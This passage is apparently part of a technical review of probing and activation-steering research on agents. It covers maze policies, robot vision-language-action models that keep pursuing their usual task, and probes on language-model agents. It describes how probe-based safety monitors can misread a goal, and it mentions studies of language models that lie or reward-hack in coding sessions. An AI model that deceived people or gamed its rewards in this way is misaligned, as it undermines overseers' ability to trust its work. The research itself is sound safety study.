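where δ is the difference of means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case for standardised, uncorrelated activations. After LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, and no other linear edit with this property changes the activations less on average.

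Some information about a concept can survive linear erasure even when the class means are equal. Suppose a score is −2, 1 and 1 in three near mazes and 0 in every far maze. Both means are 0, but two of the three near mazes score higher than every far maze. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, which measures ranking. The later layers of a policy are nonlinear and could use the remaining information, so unchanged behaviour after a linear erasure does not prove that the concept is irrelevant.

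*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT to test whether the model used them. The test measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much erasing it changed the predictions.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues used swaps and hand edits to study the inside of the maze network. They worked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the maps and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese lay and negative elsewhere. The team found ten more channels whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it. They found the channels by eye instead of fitting a probe, but they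 can make the same kind of claim, that the position of the cheese is decodable.

If the policy uses these channels only for the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if the walls are very different. Mini and colleagues tested this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40% when they differed.

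The gap is good evidence that the policy uses the encoded position. The 11% indicates that the channels also carry something else that affects behaviour. It is harder to say whether 40% is a lot, because the correct turn often stays the same when the cheese moves, for instance to another spot along the same branch. The researchers could have found a ceiling by moving the real cheese to each new position and counting how often the action changed.

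A second comparison averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Swapped channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The random channels show no sign of depending on the cheese's position, as expected of a control. The effect for the cheese-tracking channels is small, and smaller than Turner had expected. Averaging may hide much of the effect, because most squares lie in corridors where the mouse has no real choice.

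### Moving the target by hand

The swaps show that the mouse's action changes, but not that the mouse moves towards the new position. To test that, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to it. For a three-step route with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.69. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. The difference compounds over a route. At these probabilities per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

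Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. The network therefore probably also tracks the cheese in ways the team did not find.

The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. The swaps show the same pattern. The mouse went to the cheese's position in the maze that supplied the activations when that position was near the top right, but when it was at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead.

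This result is the closest the maze study comes to establishing the fourth claim, that the encoded information selects the goal. The maze stays the same while the activations change, and the mouse heads for the encoded cheese location in one case and the corner in the other. The result also agrees with the regressions, in which the distance between cheese and corner was the strongest predictor. But the evidence is a set of illustrated mazes with no count of successes, and each swap also transfers any other information in the channels.

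### Subtracting the cheese but not adding it

Another edit changes the entire layer. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it from the activations at every step.

Subtracting the vector at the starting square trivially reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese. At other squares it does not, because the vector stays the same when the mouse moves. Even so, in 100 mazes the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead of the vector made the policy incoherent.

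Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only strengthen a detection that is already clear. If so, the vector should also work in another maze where the cheese is in nearly the same place, and it did when the two positions were within about two squares of each other. In some mazes subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese, but in others the behaviour differed, so the explanation is incomplete.

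The team also built a top-right vector by changing a maze so that its reachable corner was higher up. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and subtracting it did nothing. Someone who tried only one sign of each vector could have concluded that the network does not use the information.

### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. One commenter asked why the channel was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what should change when the cheese moves.

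Turner replied that any motivation must consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that normally coincides with the cheese. On this definition, the channel is part of the motivation even if it only registers a position. Grietzer added that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they do more than store copies of one fact.

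The commenter also objected that, in an agent that makes complicated plans, changing a belief has no reliable effect on the kind of thing the agent does, though changing its values might. Turner agreed, and said that controlling such agents was not the main aim of the work.

The experiments fit the commenter's description better. Editing channel 55 changes where the mouse goes, and the cheese vector stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares away. An edit to a goal should weaken the mouse's pursuit of cheese wherever the cheese is. The top-right vector behaves more like an edit to a goal, because it often transfers between mazes. In this network, though, a position can also affect which goal the mouse pursues, so the distinction between editing a position and editing a goal is less sharp than it would be in an agent that pursued cheese everywhere.

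Another commenter proposed a way to find where the network goes beyond detecting the cheese and begins choosing its moves. Subtracting the cheese must work perfectly on the input image and should keep working in each layer that only processes the image. The layer where subtraction starts to fail would be where the network begins to choose.

### A channel whose meaning changes outside training

A follow-up on the same network examined its last convolutional layer, which is closer to the action outputs. It compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so the route to the cheese starts upwards in the first and to the right in the second. Channel 121's activations, summed over the map, were about 37 in the first maze and 2 in the second. Channel 73 responded in the same way to routes that start to the right.

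In large mazes with the mouse at the decision square and a sum above 30 in channel 73, the results were:

| Position of the cheese | Route to the cheese starts right | Mouse most likely goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Outside it | 33% | 98% |

A probe fitted to training-like mazes could use this channel to decode "the cheese is to the right" almost perfectly, and it would then fail when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse responds to the channel in the same way in both cases, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often indicates the way to the corner rather than to the cheese.

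The follow-up tested whether channel 121 drives the movement by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is usually wrong. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. Zero is an ordinary value for this channel, so the edit probably did not put the network in an unusual state.

This shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but not where the network selects a goal. The mazes were chosen because the cheese lies the other way, so weakening any "up" signal should help the mouse reach it. The network probably combines the positions of the cheese and the corner somewhere between the middle layer and channel 121's layer, but nobody has traced that step yet.

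### Several goals in a fixed order

The multi-goal agent discussed earlier plays a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. A linear probe on the third convolutional layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. The same channels responded to all four targets, but at different average levels.

That suggested a crude edit, adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the unedited agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze after these edits.

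A further test suggests that the activations mark places in the maze, rather than encoding which key to pursue through their average level. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each item. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross sent the agent into the fourth arm every time. When the items changed places, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. Adding a constant may therefore work because it makes the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game. Many of the single-location edits in the study also needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

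### Controllers that learn to steer

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a training procedure to find the edit. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order. The data did not label which square an agent was heading for.

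In a six-layer transformer, linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards. With four possible subgoals, guessing would score about 25%. The researchers then froze the network and trained a controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e′ = e + Ue

Switching on controllers in the right order led the network through sequences that were longer than those it had trained on and in new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, although probes could decode the subgoal from those layers almost to the last one. This is probably because the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a move, so an edit near the output comes too late to affect the move.

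These controllers needed labels for the subgoals. A second system, the metacontroller, learned without them. At each step it mixes a newly proposed control code z̃ with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The old code stays in use when β is near 0 and is replaced by the new code when β is near 1. After training, β was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it rose when the expert changed subgoals. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the metacontroller and the base network together, that version switched only once for most settings, at the very start. The useful switching therefore depended on structure that the frozen network had already learned.

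Reusing a single code gave a more modest result. The researchers took codes that had been active when a simulated four-legged robot reached a given colour and applied them midway through runs in other layouts. The robot reached the intended colour in 36% of runs, up from 23% without the edit. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

This is direct evidence that changing activations can switch an agent from one subgoal to another. It is weaker evidence about how the network switches on its own, because a controller trained on expert behaviour learns whatever edit produces that behaviour, whether or not the network ever makes a similar change itself.

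### How a successful edit can mislead

Edited activations may be unlike any that the network produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although each number is normal by itself. They found that several common kinds of edit shift activations outside the normal range. The shift is harmless if later layers do not respond to it, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never otherwise uses.

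*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a three-unit network in which this happens. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always 0, but any other value would count double in the output. Unit 3 copies the input and produces the output.

For an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first input's value along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 with the second input's value raises both units by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5, even though the network normally computes its output entirely through unit 3.

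Two checks expose the problem. The researcher can remove unit 1, which has no connection to the output, from the direction and swap along the rest. The effect then disappears, because unit 2 is 0 in both runs. The researcher can also measure how much the remaining part varies across ordinary inputs, and here it does not vary at all. Comparing with random directions would be less useful, because few of them would activate a dormant pathway that a training procedure can find.

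Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it by planting hidden pathways in four language models, all inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test. When they trained DAS to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except with pathways designed to keep every unit within its normal range. Training leads DAS to use a planted pathway when that is easier than using the model's natural one. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, at most 7% of successes in the smallest model relied mainly on the planted pathways.

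The distance between edited and normal activations did not identify these cases. On the "he" or "she" task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway typically left activations closer to normal than genuine successes did. A better test restricted the later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared.

In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard edits. This is only partly reassuring, because the test missed many false successes on planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of them when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual.

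A very large effect can also be a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared changes along learned directions with swaps of the whole state, which require no training. In one language model that judged film reviews, changing the state along a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the whole effect. When the direction was trained to match the natural effect instead of maximising it, most of the excess disappeared.

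The same comparison would help with policies. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 because it steered the mouse well in one maze, so the strength of the steering is weak evidence of how strongly the network normally relies on channel 55.

### How a failed edit can mislead

The simplest reason for a failed edit is that the network also has the information elsewhere. Setting all of channel 55 to zero reduced cheese-seeking only slightly, which is unsurprising because at least ten other channels also track the cheese. Later components can also compensate for damage to earlier ones. Sharkey and colleagues list this backup behaviour as an unsolved problem in tracing mechanisms in networks.

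An edit may also be too weak, come too late, or conflict with activations that the researcher left unchanged, as may have happened with the Sokoban agent's plans. Like the added cheese vector, it may push a quantity that is already at its limit. Failed attempts to steer robot policies may have the same explanations.

Swapping the whole layer also helps here. In a network without memory or connections that bypass the layer, copying every activation from a second maze must reproduce the action probabilities for that maze. If those probabilities are the same as for the first maze, this pair can't be used to test whether the policy uses what the probe finds. If they differ and a swap along the probe's direction has no effect, that direction probably doesn't cause the difference between these two mazes. Repeating this over many pairs, and with several directions at once, gradually rules out the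 possibility that the network has a second copy of the information.

### Is a probe only a source of hypotheses?

Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might play a causal role, and should confirm those hypotheses with interventions or other methods. They allow that a correlation may sometimes be acceptable, provided it holds in the situations where people will use the probe.

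The strict rule seems right for claims about mechanism, because probes can often decode information that does not control the policy's behavior. However, someone who only wants a warning that the mouse is about to ignore the cheese needs a probe that is reliable in new mazes, and does not need to know why it works.

It is hard to show that a correlation will hold in new situations. When the cheese is outside the training region, channel 73 no longer reliably indicates that the cheese is to the right, but it still predicts with 98% accuracy that the mouse will go right. Researchers can discover this difference without editing the network by testing mazes with the cheese inside and outside that region. Interventions are more valuable when researchers cannot collect examples of the new situations in advance, because a channel that drives the movement is more likely to keep predicting it than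 one that only correlated with it in training.

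## Robot policies that encode an instruction without following it

Mini and colleagues could change the maze agent's target only by moving the cheese or editing activations. Robots that take written instructions are easier to test, because a researcher can request a different goal by changing one word, without altering the scene. When several groups did this in 2026, the robots mostly kept pursuing the old goal, although researchers could decode the new one from their activations with linear probes.

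### From words to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that receives camera images, the state of the robot's arm and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and returns a short sequence of movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two current VLAs, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. Each has a backbone, which is a model already trained on images and text, and an action expert, which over several steps turns random numbers into movements. The action expert can access the instruction only through the backbone's activations.

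Developers train these policies to reproduce demonstrations. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a policy that ignores the instruction and does the usual task will match the demonstrations as well as one that follows the instruction. The same ambiguity led the CoinRun agent to run past the coin.

In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies without instructions on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, so it could often infer the task from the picture. In the one group of tasks that all share a scene, its success rate fell to 10.2%.

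### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. They kept each scene fixed and replaced the object named in the instruction with another that was visible and within reach. In the simulated scenes, the policies had also encountered all these objects in training.

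| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

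The robots usually completed the original task, so this is not a failure of capability. It fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation if we replace earning reward with matching the demonstrations.

The scene never changed, so the original object was always in its usual place, and the robots may have been heading for that place rather than for the object. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a simulated fruit-picking task. When the instruction named a different fruit, π0.5 still reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. When the instruction stayed the same but the requested fruit swapped positions with another object, π0.5 grasped the requested fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the fruit's old location.

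The presence of the usual task's object probably matters too. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the scene, the average success rate of three policies on new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

### The words do have an effect

Language still affects what these policies do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences, the success rate of π0.5 on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the object-picking scenes. Replacing only the nouns with random ones lowered it only to 96.6%.

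Wulff and Cangelosi found a similar difference inside GR00T N1.7. They estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributes to the error that an altered instruction causes. Naming an object that was not in the scene had about as much effect as using a synonym for the right one. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a much larger effect, although it barely changed the overall pattern of activations. They measured error against the original demonstration, so their results show that the words influence the movements, but not that the robot follows them correctly.

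A remedy that Fang and colleagues tried gives some evidence about the direction of this influence. They computed the movements with the instruction and without it, then exaggerated the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight than usual. With a separately trained policy without language providing a_without, this raised the rate at which π0.5 completed the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which it completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The instruction therefore seems to push the robot somewhat towards the right object, but much of the effect of exaggerating it was only to disrupt the old behaviour.

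### What the probe was reading

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the requested object could still be decoded from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They paired each scene with six objects, which gave 60 conditions from ten simulated scenes and 36 from six real ones. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens (words or parts of words) and fitted a linear probe to predict the object named in the instruction. They used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out conditions, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on these tasks.

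The probes could have achieved this by detecting the object's name in the instruction. Every instruction was "pick up the … and place it in the basket". Suppose each word is one token, so the instruction has ten. Before the first layer, each token is a fixed vector for its word. The average token vectors for the "milk" and "ketchup" instructions therefore differ by a tenth of the difference between those two word vectors, whatever the scene. A linear probe could use this difference to identify the object before the network does any processing, so a baseline probe on the raw input would leave almost no room for improvement.

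The probe's high accuracy shows that the object's name is not lost in the backbone, and Jiang and colleagues claim little more than that. They state that the probe does not show that the policy uses the name or has connected it to the right object in the picture. The probe also gives no evidence that the network ever decided to fetch the milk and then failed to do so.

The scene probe, which used the same averaged activations and was also nearly perfect, is more informative about what the network computes. All six real scenes came with the same six instructions, so a probe given only the words would be right one time in six. The backbone must therefore have added visual information to the activations at the instruction's positions.

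To probe for the robot's decision, a researcher would have to label each trial with the object the robot went for, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's future pushes. But the robot nearly always goes for the scene's usual object, so a probe could predict its choice from the scene alone. A useful test would compare trials in the same scene where π0.5 switched to the new object with trials where it did not.

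These results show that a probe can decode a goal that the policy is not pursuing. A safety monitor that reported the decoded object as the robot's goal would seem almost perfectly accurate in ordinary tests, where the instruction names the scene's usual object, but in the trials with altered instructions it would report "milk" while the arm reached for the ketchup.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the same problem. A classifier identified the type of prompt from π0.5's activations with 99.3% accuracy, but when the robot was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

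### Why the name has so little influence

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the instruction contributes too little to the movements and that fine-tuning organises the activations around scenes. To measure the instruction's contribution, they added up the vectors that attention carries from each input token to the action expert and compared their lengths. Instruction tokens accounted for about 26% to 28% of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks.

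The instruction's share is a poor measure of its influence. A random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate by about a third in both LIBERO's object-picking scenes and the standard version of RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was about fifteen times larger on LIBERO. A short signal can determine which way an arm goes while images supply most of the detail about how to get there. Jiang and colleagues also show the tokens for "BBQ sauce" still attending to the tomato sauce in the picture, but only in a single example.

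The evidence on fine-tuning is more systematic. They split the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variance only the scene could explain:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object alone)

U_object was calculated in the same way. In every analysed layer from the second onwards, fine-tuning raised the scene's share and lowered the object's share in all 12 components. A probe can still classify the objects perfectly after such a change, because it needs only a direction that separates them, even if that direction accounts for little of the total variance.

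This explanation is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the reorganisation causes the failure. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on data with several tasks in each scene could test this. If the copy followed new instructions but its activations were just as dominated by scenes, the explanation would be wrong.

### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

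Bhardwaj and colleagues' definitions help clarify such claims. Let z(x) be the activations for an input x, and let ζ(x) be the true value of some feature, such as the height of the object named in the instruction. A linear probe φ(z) = w·z + b estimates ζ. Let T be a change to the input that alters the feature, such as naming a different object.

A feature is weakly decodable if the probe's average loss is low on held-out inputs like those it was fitted to:

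average of loss(φ(z(x)), ζ(x))

It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, also has a low loss on the changed inputs:

average of loss(φ(z(T(x))), ζ(T(x)))

To test steerability, the researcher leaves the input alone and changes the probe's output by the right amount, using the same kind of minimal edit as Taufeeque and colleagues:

z̃ = z(x) + w · (ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²

The feature is steerable if the policy then acts as it would on the changed input, so that this average is small:

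average of d(π(z̃), π(z(T(x))))

Here d measures the difference between two distributions over actions.

Suppose that in the probe's training data, the instruction always names a red mug that is 10 cm above the table. A probe that outputs the mug's height regardless of the instruction will pass the first test. If the instruction names a blue bowl at 4 cm instead, the probe will be off by 6 cm and fail the second test.

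Weak decodability is close to "decodable" as defined earlier, but has no stated baseline. Strong decodability also tests the probe out of distribution, but does not test whether the policy uses the feature. The name of the requested object would easily pass this test, since a probe that reads the word will follow any change to it. Steerability is a strict version of "used by the policy", because the actions must match those for the changed input. None of the three properties establishes that a feature selects the goal.

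### A progress probe that ignores the instruction

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these definitions to task progress in π0.5, after fine-tuning on ten simulated tasks. They defined progress as the share of time remaining,

τ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current step and T is the length of a successful demonstration, so τ falls from 1 to 0. A linear probe on the first layer of the backbone's language model reached an R² of 0.95. Its advantage survived a shuffled-label control.

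The comparison with the raw input is less convincing. On new episodes of one task, a probe on the activations had an R² of 0.81, while a probe on the raw observations had an R² of −2,628. Always guessing the average would score about 0, so the second probe had failed. A small probe on the arm's position would be a better baseline, since that position alone may reveal much about how far a task has progressed.

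The researchers then changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images and the arm's state the same. The probe's output hardly changed. They conclude that the probe relies on vision and that progress is not strongly decodable with it.

Whether the probe was wrong depends on which task it should measure progress on. The robot had made no progress towards fetching the apple. But π0.5 keeps reaching for the pear regardless of the instruction, so the probe's output may have been a good estimate of progress on the task the policy was carrying out.

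To make the probe respond to language, Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained it at layer 10 with examples of altered instructions, all labelled τ = 1, meaning no progress. The new loss also penalised the probe unless its output for the altered instruction exceeded its output for the original by a margin that grew during the episode. The retrained probe stayed near 1 under altered instructions and still fell during normal episodes, but its R² on normal episodes was only 0.33. Noisy labels explain part of the drop in R², and progress is also harder to read at layer 10.

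Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but their definition requires a probe to handle changed inputs without refitting. Altered instructions are no longer a new kind of input once they are in the training data. The probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the named object and the robot's movements, which would be useful but is different from measuring progress on the new task. It would be more informative to test the probe on kinds of task for which its training data included no altered instructions.

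### Why a failed edit settles little

To test whether progress could be steered, Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the activations at layer 0 to make the robot seem 20% further along. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's movements did not become more like those at the corresponding later point in the demonstration. They conclude that progress is not steerable, though they note that they tried only one direction, layer and strength.

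The policy may still use progress despite this result. The edit disappeared after layer 0, so later layers may have recomputed progress from the images and used that unedited value. The standard for success was also very demanding. The images still showed the arm in its old position, so even a policy that used progress sensibly would have to move from there instead of making the movements that suit a later position.

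Experiments by Grant and colleagues on π0.5 show how much the choice of layer matters. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in a scene that allowed several tasks, and added a direction to the backbone's activations at the filler's positions. The direction came from the difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. A pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed. At layer 2, the results were:

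| Condition | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction of equal size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

The successful edit is good evidence that the encoded goal information can select the robot's goal, which is the fourth and most demanding of the claims set out earlier. The failure at layers 9 and 13 therefore did not mean that the policy ignores this information. The evidence applies to scenes where the picture leaves the task open and no other instruction competes. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the same edit would make a robot abandon a scene's usual task.

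### Detecting a stalled robot

The progress probe still proved useful as an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared its output with the progress expected at that time:

V(t) = φ(z) − (1 − t / expected duration)

If a task normally takes 100 steps, the share of the task remaining at step 60 should be 0.4. A probe output of 0.75 gives V = 0.35, which suggests that the robot has stalled. The alarm sounds when V exceeds a chosen threshold.

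They tested the progress detector on episodes in which they added noise, blur, colour shifts or black patches to the images partway through. With one score per episode, it had an AUROC of 0.96. The best detector trained on examples of disturbed episodes scored 0.89 on types of disturbance it had not seen. On new tasks, the trained detector did better, scoring 0.92 against 0.85 for the progress detector. The failed steering experiment does not count against the progress detector, because an alarm has to be reliable but does not have to influence the policy's behaviour.

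Some of the detector's success may come from the elapsed time, t, in its formula. Even if the probe's output never changed, V would keep rising with t, so any episode that ran far beyond its expected duration would eventually set off the alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare their detector with one that only counts steps. The disturbed images may also have changed the probe's output directly, whether or not the arm had stalled.

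The detector would probably miss the failure that Jiang and colleagues found. When a robot is asked for milk but efficiently fetches the ketchup, the task takes about the usual time, and the original progress probe gives nearly the same output as if the robot had been asked for ketchup, so V would stay close to zero throughout.

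## Probes on language-model agents

To fit a probe on a language-model agent, researchers first have to label each reply with a strategy, which can be harder than fitting the probe. The agent acts mostly by writing text, and the same sentence can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another. A wrong goal is easier to see in a robot that fetches ketchup when someone asks for milk.

### What to label

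Some choices of language-model agents are almost as easy to record as whether the mouse in a maze reaches the cheese. For example, an assistant following a group conversation either speaks or stays silent, and an agent on a grid steps in one of four directions.

Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and defines the model's beliefs as whatever it asserts consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a concrete version of this definition, counting a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This version requires a question with a known answer, so it doesn't cover an agent that leaves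 an awkward fact out of a report.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without doing the intended task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 103 long coding sessions, divided into sentence-length segments. Another language model labelled the segments, with an F1 of 0.784 against human labels. Some of the segments it labelled as hacking only discussed a hack, which the coding model sometimes went on to reject. A probe fitted to such labels may therefore partly detect the topic of hacking rather than the decision to hack.

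### A map and a plan in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes drawn in text characters. The model reasons in writing, then outputs one move towards the goal square. It usually moves well, but objects that look like goals can distract it. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A random step on an open grid brings an agent closer to a given square up to half the time, so the key probably does attract the model, but less than the 75% figure suggests.

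To find out what the model encodes about the maze, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They trained probes to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a small neural network for 75.7%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

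The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because this linear probe could not have read a map stored in any form. Its score for "goal" at square (x, y) is

w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the vector of activations. Within one maze, w·h is the same number for every square, so the activations can raise or lower the score everywhere but cannot pick out one square. The Sokoban probes did not have this limitation, because each read activations stored at its own square. A fair linear test here would predict the goal's row and column directly from h.

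The map that the neural network decodes is coarse. It marks several squares around the true position of the goal, although its best guess is on average less than two steps away, even on 15 × 15 grids. After the written reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. For the moves, the researchers used small transformers that output ten moves at once, so these figures do not come from linear probes either:

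| Decoder | Next move, before reasoning | Next move, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.49% |

The decoder scores 66.49%, against 25% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret the results as a shift from the layout of the maze towards the immediate action. That is plausible, but the decoder's score is a poor measure of how far the model has settled on a move. They note elsewhere that after the reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The decoder uses only three tokens, while the model can still attend to everything it has written.

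For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful. The two-layer decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for five independent guesses. But successive moves are not independent. If the agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time, a decoder that guesses one direction at random and repeats it will get all five moves right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of cases. This result is therefore weak evidence of a plan five moves long.

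Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent's wrong moves in the real maze would be right in the decoded one. On average, 57.9% were. Some of these matches must be accidental, since one or two of the four moves are usually right wherever the goal is. Of all the agent's moves on 11 × 11 grids, 84.1% fit the real maze and 77.3% fit the decoded one.

The final experiment copied in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens of the maze. Copying all layers at once at those tokens did change it. The experiments show that the model uses the text of the maze, but not that it uses the map decoded at the end of the prompt.

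### Did the agent decide before it reasoned?

If a probe can predict an agent's decision before the agent has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification written afterwards. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, which read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Without written reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it wrote out its reasoning.

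Mendi and Bent fitted linear probes to predict the decision and compared them with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The figures are AUROC:

| Policy and moment | Activations | Conversation text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning policy, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning policy, after reasoning | 0.976 | |
| Policy trained to answer directly, at the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

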